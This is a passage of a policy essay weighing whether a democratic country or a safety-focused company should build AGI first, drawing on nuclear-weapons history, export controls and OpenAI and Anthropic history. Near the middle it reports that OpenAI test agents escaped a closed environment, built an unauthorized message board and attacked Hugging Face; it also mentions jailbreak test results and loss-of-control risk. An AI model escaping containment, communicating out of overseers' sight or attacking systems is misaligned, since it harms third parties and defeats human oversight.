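For the next four years, no other country had an atomic bomb. This monopoly is the closest thing in history to the lead described in premise 3, but it gave the United States little power over its main rival. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, had hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with in Europe. At a conference in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and conceded nothing important. While the American monopoly lasted, Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948,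 Stalin blockaded West Berlin that June, and Mao's forces won the Chinese civil war in 1949.

The historian David Holloway, drawing on Soviet sources in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concluded that the monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about using force, because he did not want a war. It also made him less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look intimidated. Melvyn Leffler, in *A Preponderance of Power* (1992), found that the monopoly emboldened American officials. They expected Stalin to avoid war, so they were more willing to revive West Germany and commit to defending Western Europe. The monopoly therefore helped the United States protect what it already had but did little to win concessions from the Soviet Union.

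One reason is that the monopoly was weaker than it looked. Using declassified records, the historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948, none of them assembled. Bombers would have needed to fly thousands of miles to drop them, and Soviet troops could have overrun much of Western Europe in the meantime. Another reason is that Truman was not prepared to start a preventive war, although a few prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with one while the monopoly lasted. A government could have what looks like a decisive strategic advantage and decline to use it because doing so would mean killing millions of people.

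The monopoly also made it harder to reach an agreement on controlling the bomb. In 1944 Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, proposed telling the Soviets about the bomb before it was used and inviting them to help control it, but Churchill refused. In March 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international body take over all dangerous nuclear work. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* attributes the report largely to Oppenheimer. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version of the proposal to the United Nations in June. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working.

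The Soviets rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make the American advantage permanent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on the subject and finds that scholars also blame the plan's failure on secrecy, American domestic politics and states' reluctance to give up sovereignty. In *We Now Know* (1997), John Lewis Gaddis stresses Stalin's distrust. According to Homeland Security Newswire, China has interpreted recent American calls to slow AI much as Moscow interpreted the plan.

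The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. A month earlier, the Central Intelligence Agency had estimated that the most probable date was mid-1953. Soviet spies had by then obtained about 10,000 typewritten pages, by one Soviet estimate that Ord reports. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Ord notes that historians often credit the spies with saving the Soviet program one to two years, so without them the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years. The American lead on the hydrogen bomb was much shorter. The United States tested one in 1952, and the Soviets tested a weapon that used some fusion in 1953, although their first full hydrogen bomb came in 1955.

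### Racing an opponent who is not racing

In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) treats the atomic bomb as a warning. He argues that brilliant and well-meaning people joined a crash program to beat Germany, which had no such program, and that American military planners made the same mistake in the late 1950s.

The planners feared a "missile gap". After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the US Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem and declined to join the pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site, when the United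 States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, but he had been bluffing.

Belfield concludes that the United States brought both weapons into the world sooner than necessary and made the Cold War more dangerous. He thinks the bomb might otherwise have come as much as a decade later, after Stalin's death in 1953, when the great powers might have found it easier to agree on controls. He advises against supporting a crash program to build AGI without high confidence that a rival has one. He suggests watching how much a rival government spends, where it uses large amounts of computing power, and whether its best researchers stop publishing. Soviet physicists used this last sign in 1940, when they noticed that well-known American names had disappeared from the journals.

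Several readers of Belfield's essay objected that he judged the scientists with hindsight. One argued that if there was a real chance of Hitler becoming the only leader with atomic bombs, Roosevelt and the physicists made the right decision given what they knew. Ord agrees that racing Germany was reasonable, although he thinks that signs of the American project spurred the Germans on slightly, making a German bomb a little more likely. Belfield grants the point about the early years, but replies that accurate intelligence in 1942 would have been very valuable, and that neither arms program stopped when the truth came out, in 1944 and 1961.

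Another reader objected that Belfield had chosen his cases selectively. American officials had also underestimated a rival, as when the Soviet atomic test of 1949 surprised them, and two overestimates do not show which error is more common. Belfield accepted this too, saying that he had meant to give a cautionary tale and had not tried to measure a pattern. He does have other examples of overestimates. In the mid-1950s, the United States built a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers, partly because it believed the Soviets had hundreds of long-range bombers. They had about thirty of the new type it feared. In the 1970s, the Soviets built up the largest biological weapons program in history, partly because they wrongly assumed that the Americans were secretly keeping theirs.

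A deeper objection is that without the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union might have built the bomb anyway and had a monopoly of its own. Barak thinks the bomb would have come several years later, and probably in several countries at about the same time. Physicists in at least six countries had seen that a bomb was possible, and the cost of building one fell as people learned how. After the war, for example, Soviet and American engineers found a way to enrich uranium with centrifuges about 50 times as efficiently as the wartime plants.

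This is good evidence for premise 2 over a few decades, but weaker evidence over a few years, because the Soviet program was partly a response to the American one. Ord reports that the Soviet Union expanded its program in 1942, after learning that other countries were working on a bomb, and again after the bombing of Hiroshima proved that one would work. A delay of several years would have mattered a great deal for Belfield's purposes. A government deciding whether to hurry toward AGI therefore needs to ask whether its rival would eventually get there, and how soon if nobody hurried.

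### The two technologies feature by feature

How much this history applies to AGI depends on what the two technologies have in common. The last column of the table shows how each feature, as it applies to AGI, affects the case for being first.

| Feature | Atomic bomb | AGI | Effect on the premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden threshold or gradual gains | Nothing explodes below a critical mass; above it, one bomb can destroy a city | Models have improved step by step, though an intelligence explosion could change that | Weakens 3, unless there is an intelligence explosion |
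| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium, from very large plants | Advanced chips, which few companies can make | Weakens 2 and strengthens 3, because a leader or an alliance can hold others back |
| Secrecy | Failed against Soviet spies | Probably harder for companies that sell products and compete for staff | Weakens 3 |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs its own fissile material | Anyone with the model's files and enough chips can run it | Weakens 3 and 5, because thieves can catch up or cause harm |
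| Civilian use | None for the bomb itself | Nearly every kind of work | Strengthens 1 and 2 |
| Deterrence | Two nuclear powers can each threaten to destroy the other | Nobody knows whether a similar balance would hold | Strengthens 3 if AGI could defeat nuclear forces, but weakens 5 if rivals fear that it could |
| Ability to act by itself | None | Possibly a great deal | Weakens 4 and 5 |

The atomic bomb was a bigger jump over earlier weapons on some measures than on others. Ord calculates that plutonium releases about two million times as much energy per kilogram as the best earlier explosive. But an early atomic bomb was probably no better per dollar than ordinary explosives, and a conventional raid on Tokyo in March 1945 had already killed about 100,000 people in one night. AGI would be similar if it initially cost more to run than the people it could replace.

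The physicists could also foresee their threshold. In 1941 the British report on the bomb predicted an explosion equal to 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb produced about 13,000 tons, using several times as much uranium as the report had assumed. The report's cost estimate was much less accurate, and the uranium plants ended up costing more than 40 times as much as it predicted. AI companies, by contrast, know fairly well what a large computer will cost, but Barak notes that nobody can predict very far ahead what the resulting systems will be able to do.

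The comparison works best for chips. Governments can limit access to the most advanced chips, just as they limit access to uranium and enrichment plants. Even with uranium, though, control only delayed a determined state. The United States and Britain held about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, yet Soviet troops found enough uranium in Germany to bring their first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. Hatz reports two reasons why AI would be harder to control. Chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would have more trouble finding them, and a trained model can leak in a way that has no nuclear counterpart. A spy who stole a finished AGI would need only enough computers to run it, while one who stole the plans for a bomb still had to build plants like those at Hanford or Oak Ridge.

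Groves discovered that trying to hide information can reveal its importance. A few days after Hiroshima, his office released an official history of the project, the Smyth Report, so that scientists would know what they could safely discuss. One sentence mentioned a technical problem in reactors that the censors had meant to conceal, and they removed it from the second printing. Soviet analysts compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important. The most valuable secret was that a bomb was possible. A public demonstration of AGI would likewise show that AGI is possible to every government that had hesitated to fund it. Ord thinks that even an AI laboratory as closely guarded as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas within about two months to two years. He concludes that nobody should put off safety research in the hope of using a lead to finish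 it.

Civilian use makes AGI much harder to abandon than the bomb was. The wartime government could have canceled the Manhattan Project without harming anyone's business. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze cites a colleague's remark that stopping it would not have caused a stock market crash, whereas AI now depends on private investors who expect a return. This supports premise 2 in a way that the bomb never did, because companies would go on building AI even if no government thought it was in a race. Civilian use also means that a government would find it hard to keep AGI to itself. Armies already depend on electricity, steel and computers without owning those industries, and they keep secret only the last few steps in turning these products into weapons.

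Deterrence and independent action count most heavily against the comparison. The great powers survived their mistakes about nuclear weapons partly because each could threaten the others with retaliation. If AGI let its owner find and disable nuclear forces, premise 3 would be much more plausible than it was in 1945. But a rival would also have a stronger motive to attack before the project finished, perhaps by sabotage. A bomb also has no aims of its own, so Truman's judgment settled what happened to the American bombs. If a government lost control of AGI, the government's intentions would make no difference, however good they were.

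### What an analogy can establish

Someone who argues from analogy predicts that a new case will turn out like a familiar one because the two share certain features. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, argued in the 1960s that the shared features must be the ones that caused the outcome in the familiar case. AI and the bomb both came out of scientific breakthroughs, frightened their inventors and interested armies, but these similarities don't explain why the American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years or why it brought so little control.

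The explanations are the small stockpile, the slow bombers, the Soviet army in Europe, the spies and Truman's reluctance to start a war. An advocate of being first can accept this and still believe AGI would be different. If an AGI could copy itself a million times and disable a rival's weapons without killing anyone, whoever had it would not be held back by a small stockpile or by a reluctance like Truman's. A skeptic has to argue that AGI would be as slow to spread or as awkward to use as the early bomb was. They disagree about what AGI could do, and more detail about the 1940s won't resolve that.

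The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is enough to disprove the claim that sole possession of a revolutionary weapon always lets a country dictate to its rivals, but a single case cannot show how often it would. Ord learns somewhat more from the history by treating it as a natural experiment, since all five of the major powers he studies worked on the bomb during the same war. He can therefore compare their scientists, managers and mistakes, but this is still the history of one technology. He recommends reading it as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land".

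People also tend to choose historical comparisons that ended tolerably well. Tooze objects that the usual comparisons for the present, including the nuclear arms race, have the unspoken and comforting conclusion that the powers managed the race and the West won the Cold War. Because nobody could write the history of a race that ended in extinction, humanity's survival of the nuclear race is weaker evidence for premise 5 than it seems. It is weaker still because survival sometimes depended on the judgment or luck of a few individuals.

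### Gibbons's critique and the defense

Gibbons objects more specifically that the analogy hides how loosely companies control AI. The American president alone can order a nuclear attack, a power known as sole authority. The heads of AI companies similarly decide by themselves whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order. An AI executive has no democratic mandate and answers mainly to investors. Gibbons wants oversight and regulation that apply to every company, because she does not think relying on corporate goodwill is sound policy.

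This is a problem mainly for the corporate version of premise 4. A company may be more careful than its rivals today, but outsiders have few ways to make it stay careful once it is ahead. A supporter of the national version could reply that the government should take charge, as it did in 1942. That would bring back the safeguards Gibbons describes, though she acknowledges legitimate questions about how well they work in practice.

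Her other argument is about surety, the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. The armed forces guard their warheads and build in systems to prevent unauthorized use, while AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. Gibbons acknowledges that the companies have held back some dangerous systems, but she thinks the pressure to distribute models makes harmful behavior difficult to prevent.

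Her main example is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a closed environment set up an unauthorized message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also got out onto the internet and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information that would help with their task. Gibbons concludes that surety looks much harder for advanced AI than for nuclear weapons. She would tighten the security of test environments, delay the release of more capable models and strictly limit AI systems' work on improving themselves. Each of these measures would delay a developer, so anyone who accepts her argument has to accept a smaller lead or slow the rivals down too.

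The incident is also a reason to doubt that secrecy or government ownership would be enough. The agents caused harm before any release to the public. A state laboratory that never sold its AGI would avoid the commercial pressure that worries Gibbons, but it would still have to keep the system contained while testing it.

Hatz offers the fullest defense of the analogy. She accepts most of the differences that critics list but replies that many uses of nuclear history do not require the two technologies to be closely alike. Scholars borrow concepts such as deterrence to specify where AI would depart from them. They cite failures such as the Baruch Plan to warn against proposals that would lock in one country's lead. They also point to the plans of 1946 to show that governments have seriously considered radical ideas before. Even the differences can be useful, because they can show that a successful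 nuclear policy would fail for AI.

LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that for AI, as for nuclear weapons, governing the technology domestically is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* argues that the Manhattan Project shows scientists have real influence over what their governments build, and so bear responsibility for it. Belfield similarly says that neither the bomb nor the missiles would have come so soon without experts who campaigned for them and agreed to do the work.

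Unlike these uses of the comparison, the call for a new Manhattan Project depends on AGI behaving like a bomb. It takes a policy that worked in 1945, in that the United States finished first, and applies it directly to a different technology. Hatz says that applying a policy directly in this way requires the two cases to be closely similar. But AGI differs most from the bomb in being easy to copy and possibly able to act by itself, and those features matter most to whether being first would be safe or worth much.

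## Why might a democratic country need to build AGI first?

The case for a democracy building AGI first requires only that an authoritarian government could do lasting harm by getting it first, and that a democracy could prevent this by getting it sooner. Both could be true even if AGI is not a kind of bomb. Advocates give three reasons for a democracy to lead: to stop an authoritarian rival from dominating everyone else, to gain time to make AI safe, and to set the terms on which other countries receive it. They usually combine these reasons, but each requires a different kind of lead and might call for different policies.

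### Preventing domination

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the first full case for a democratic country to build AGI before its rivals in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected an intelligence explosion to compress decades of military research into a few years. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft, and it destroyed about 3,000 tanks while losing 31. Aschenbrenner thought a country a year or two ahead on superintelligence might have a similar advantage over a great power, and might even be able to disable its nuclear forces. *The Free World Must Prevail*, his essay on China, warned that authoritarian governments could use superintelligence to conquer the world and control their own people completely.

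A dictatorship that builds AGI first could use it against its own people. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police officers and informers, who sometimes refuse orders. A coup in Moscow collapsed in August 1991 partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building. Anthropic (2026) argues in *2028* that powerful AI may free governments from this dependence on human enforcers. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. If a regime no longer needed people to enforce its orders, it might never fall. Anyone who believes this may think that losing the race to a dictatorship would be almost as bad as a catastrophe for everyone.

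A rival could do serious harm with AI far less capable than superintelligence. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, can find weaknesses in software by itself and combine them into an attack. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used the weaknesses it found to get further into American infrastructure. Anthropic is describing its own product, but this is a plausible example of how a lead of a few months could matter.

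In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies take the lead by securing its supply of chips, building quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its rivals. The coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the democracies without a serious rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of the race to superintelligence, quotes both phrases and observes that such statements give China and Russia good reason to fear for their security.

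Even if the advocates are right about the danger, they have only shown that no authoritarian government should get far ahead. A democracy a few weeks behind might be safe, because it could build its own defenses before the rival had put a new system to use. The democracy needs to be first only if a small lead would let the rival disarm it, which depends on how long a lead could last. Advocates also assume that the democracy's leaders would not abuse the same power at home. Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told Congress that any nation developing superintelligence under present conditions could cause an existential crisis, although he was most worried about a hostile nation.

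### Gaining time for safety

Aschenbrenner also wrote that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". He thought that if democracies and dictatorships went through an intelligence explosion side by side, each would abandon caution for fear of the other. A country with a comfortable lead could pause for a few months to fix a dangerous flaw and still finish first.

Anthropic illustrates this idea with two imagined versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened the limits on China's access to chips and American models, and its own AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, with the gap growing. In the other, the United States has failed to act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic thinks such a close contest would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent precautions and would make governments reluctant to regulate.

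By September 2026, AI's growing role in AI research and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced Amodei that companies must slow down, as he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, could greatly reduce the risk. But as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*, Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, so a country three months ahead would have at most three extra months for this work.

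A country has to hurry to gain a lead in AGI, then slow down to get any safety from that lead. Slowing down will be difficult because the people who hurried will still have competitors, investors and generals to satisfy. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent because it continued after its leaders learned that Germany had no bomb.

The United States may already have a large enough lead to start slowing down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories about six or seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American laboratories so closely. Following saves effort because Chinese engineers can use methods that Americans have already proved and train models on the output of American ones. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese engineers would have less to copy and would probably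 slow down too. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the United States has room to slow down, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If these estimates are right, the safety argument supports using the existing lead more than it supports a crash program to extend it.

### Why export controls appeal to advocates of safety

Export controls can extend a country's lead in AI without speeding up its own development. The US government restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Companies need these chips to train and run AI models, and a few firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the hardest steps in chipmaking. The Biden administration introduced broad controls in October 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports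 that part of the motive was a belief that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also traces the controls to "compute governance", the idea that governments can regulate AI through the computing power it needs.

Unlike a crash program, export controls could lower the rival's chance of building AGI first without making anyone at home less careful. Suppose China is six months behind and moving as fast as the United States. If American laboratories paused development, China would catch up in six months. If a shortage of chips halved China's speed, it would need a year, so the controls would double the time available for safety work.

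In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the performance of the best American models at lower cost, and some people concluded that US export controls on chips were pointless. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* replied that the controls had become more important. If China couldn't get millions of chips, he wrote, the world would be "unipolar" at least temporarily, with only the United States and its allies having the most powerful models. They might then use those models to build better ones and make their lead last. That month, he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called in The Wall Street Journal for both faster American development and strong export controls (*Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, 2025). Of these two measures, only the controls avoid the risks of rushing AI development.

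It is hard to tell how well the controls work. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Yet Chinese models are only months behind. Anthropic attributes this to three practices:

- Smugglers bring chips into China. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.
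- Chinese companies use restricted chips in data centers in Southeast Asia. American law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them.
- Chinese laboratories use distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses them of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this.

Anthropic wants the US government to close gaps in its chip controls. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's September essay asked for an end to smuggling and remote access. A skeptic could conclude from the same practices that chip controls will always have gaps. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these restrictions because it competes with the Chinese companies they target.

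American policy has moved partly in the other direction. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that Trump had recently let Nvidia sell its H200 chips in China in return for 25% of the revenue, and that Amodei called this a "major mistake". The government still restricted Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, according to Brussels Report.

### Setting the terms

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that Chinese developers who cannot buy American chips will build on Huawei's instead, and that other countries may follow them. He worries about whose technology the world will depend on, which is a separate question from who reaches AGI first.

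The White House took a similar view in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan presents competition with China as a race to have the largest AI ecosystem, on the theory that the winner will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It proposes speeding up construction of data centers and power supplies, selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and applications, and enforcing the chip controls more strictly. Most of these measures would make sense even if AGI were decades away.

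A country that depends on a foreign supplier for AI gives that supplier some power over it. If a developing country ran its public services on a Chinese model, the Chinese government might be able to censor the model's answers, read its users' data or cut off access during a dispute. An American supplier would have similar power, so a government allied with neither country might prefer a choice between the two. Advocates of the United States building AGI first must also argue that American terms for supplying it would be better for the people who have to accept them.

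Building AGI first may not be enough to set the rules for it. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba have data centers in much of the world, especially in poorer countries, and offer models that are slightly worse than American ones but cheaper. China gains influence even though American companies developed the technology first, as Ding's theory of how technologies spread would predict. Anthropic therefore wants the United States to promote exports of American AI now, before other countries commit to Chinese suppliers.

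This aim can conflict with gaining time for safety. Selling H200 chips to China might keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but it would also help them catch up. Anthropic hopes that a large lead would give the United States leverage to bring China into agreements on AI. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) doubts that China would accept a deal that left it permanently in second place.

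### A 10% risk against a 20% risk

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government builds superintelligence even though it fears the result. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain a decisive strategic advantage. The United States considers losing control and a decisive Chinese advantage equally bad, so it builds because holding back would double the chance of disaster.

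The example assumes that building removes any chance of China getting there first. That is reasonable for a country on the verge of finishing, but not for one with years of work ahead. It also assumes that hurrying has not pushed the chance of an accident above 10%. To relax both assumptions, let r be the chance that China gets there first despite the American effort, and let a be the chance that the United States loses control of its own system if it wins. The chance of disaster from building is then

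r + (1 − r) × a

Holding back still carries a 20% chance of disaster, so building is better only when this total is below 20%. The figures in the table are invented, except those in the first row.

| Case | r | a | Chance of disaster from building | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's example | 0% | 10% | 10% | Build |
| China responds with its own program or steals American work | 12% | 10% | 20.8% | Hold back |
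| Haste makes an accident more likely | 0% | 22% | 22% | Hold back |
| A little of both | 5% | 16% | 20.2% | Hold back |

With the accident risk at 10%, building becomes the worse choice once r exceeds about 11%, so an effort that cut China's chance from 20% to 12% would still not be worth making. If the effort raised China's chance above 20%, perhaps by alarming its leaders into a crash program, building would be the worse choice even if American engineers were certain to control their own system.

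Katzke and Futerman also give a reason to expect a high risk of accidents. To gain a decisive strategic advantage from ASI, a country would probably need its systems to improve too fast for any rival to respond. Its engineers would then have little time to find new ways of controlling those systems. The fear of a Chinese victory assumes this rapid improvement, which would also make an American accident more likely.

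The choice also depends on treating extinction and Chinese domination as equally bad. Someone who agrees with Compton that extinction is far worse than living under a tyranny will mainly want to minimize the risk of extinction. Suppose that losing control would mean extinction, and that China would have the same 10% chance of losing control as the United States. Holding back would then carry a 2% risk of extinction (10% of 20%), while building would carry a 10% risk. Building would be at least as safe for humanity only if China's chance of losing control were 50% or more.

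Advocates argue that Chinese developers would be less careful. Bauschard quotes Amodei's claim that Chinese projects would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Anthropic says that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Those tests measured protection against misuse, which is a different problem from loss of control. American companies also have a poor record on control. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This evidence doesn't come close to showing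 that a Chinese project would be five times as likely to lose control.

### A lead in what?

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues. But he objects that Amodei never explains what a lead is, how large it must be or how long it must last. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. Bauschard thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if China could carry out cyberattacks that American systems could not detect, counter or recover from. Winning a drone war would also take minerals, factories, energy and trained military units, which a better model does not supply.

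American officials have not settled the question either. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (South China Morning Post, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). Nine months earlier, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan had said the United States needed a "metric for winning" (Axios, *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*, 2025).

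Anthropic is more specific than most. It warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it divides the competition into the intelligence of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability. In intelligence, it aims for a lead of 12 to 24 months, measured by how long China would take to match a model. That figure doesn't show what the United States could do in the meantime. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from Ding's ChinAI newsletter, compares the company's views on China to religious dogma and says it is unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

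Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei fears that AI could escape human control, but when he writes about China he assumes that AI will obey whichever government owns it.

Without this definition, it is hard to apply Amodei's rule that democracies may slow down by as much as they lead. Using ChinaTalk's estimate of the gap between models, the rule would let the United States slow down by about six months. If the lead were measured by AI in manufacturing, where Acemoglu thinks China is ahead, the rule would allow no slowdown.

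## Why might a safety-minded company want to build AGI first?

The corporate version of the argument replaces the democratic country with a careful company. OpenAI's founders relied on it in 2015. Anthropic's founders later made a more modest claim, that a careful company has to be near the front.

### From "someone other than Google" to Anthropic

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator and now heads OpenAI, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought "almost definitely not", and wrote that in that case it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would earn startup-like pay if it worked. Musk replied the same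 evening that this was "Probably worth a conversation". The exchange became public through Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it.

Altman's email states premise 2, that someone will build AGI regardless, and assumes premise 4, that the new developer would handle it better. He explained how in an email a month later, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which calls safety a "first-class requirement" and proposes that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, settle hard questions about how to use the technology. That November, according to emails that OpenAI itself released, he planned bylaws requiring board approval before the release of anything that might endanger humanity.

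OpenAI's founders agreed that Google should not build AGI first, but they had not agreed on whom to trust instead. Musk feared what he called DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two years later, in September 2017, his co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman had the same fear about him. They were negotiating with Musk over a new corporate structure, and told him it could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship, so it made no sense to create a company in which Musk could become the dictator.

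OpenAI's 2018 charter said that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge" of AI because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. But if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The promise distinguishes wanting a careful developer to be first from wanting OpenAI to be first. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough, so the promise could stay in force for years without applying to anyone.

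Several OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives their reasons. They thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave well, and that competition might push companies or countries to deploy systems they could not trust. They wanted an organization that could work with the largest models and still put safety first. That plan requires staying close to the front, but it could succeed even if Anthropic always came second.

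OpenAI has since moved away from its early language. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, does not repeat the promise to help a safer rival. He makes a vaguer commitment, saying he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That overstates the change, because the old charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, notes that the company also dropped "safely" from the statement. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the 2024 version, a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. A mission statement reveals little about how engineers work, but outsiders can hold a company to it.

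Altman now says nobody should hold AGI's "ring of power" and wants to share the technology broadly. That might prevent a dictatorship but would not prevent loss of control over AGI. OpenAI's founders discussed this problem in January 2016, after an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research openly could be dangerous. Sutskever agreed that if unsafe AI was easier to build than safe AI, openness would help someone unscrupulous build it. He thought OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI.

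### How a careful company could make AI safer

Anthropic's main reason for building frontier models is that safety researchers need them. Some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. In one such method, Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles, so it has to be good enough to judge those answers. The best evidence that researchers need frontier models would be discoveries they could not have made with smaller or older ones. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the company's best safety work came from its most capable models, but OpenAI has an obvious interest in thinking so.

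Anthropic's essay describes useful research that did not need a frontier model. The company's researchers had worked out how parts of small language models operate, and they planned to study deception by training it into models too weak to do harm. Researchers who do need a frontier model only need access to one. A lab six months behind could make the same discovery six months later, and the delay would matter only if the leading models became dangerous in the meantime.

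A careful company might also set an example. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete to improve their safeguards. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before its models reached certain dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have adopted such frameworks since Anthropic did.

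It is less clear how much of this happened because Anthropic builds frontier models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) says he developed and pitched the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, before he joined Anthropic full-time in 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks. Anthropic deserves credit for going first and showing that a working company could adopt such a policy, but the idea came from outside the company and governments supplied some of the pressure.

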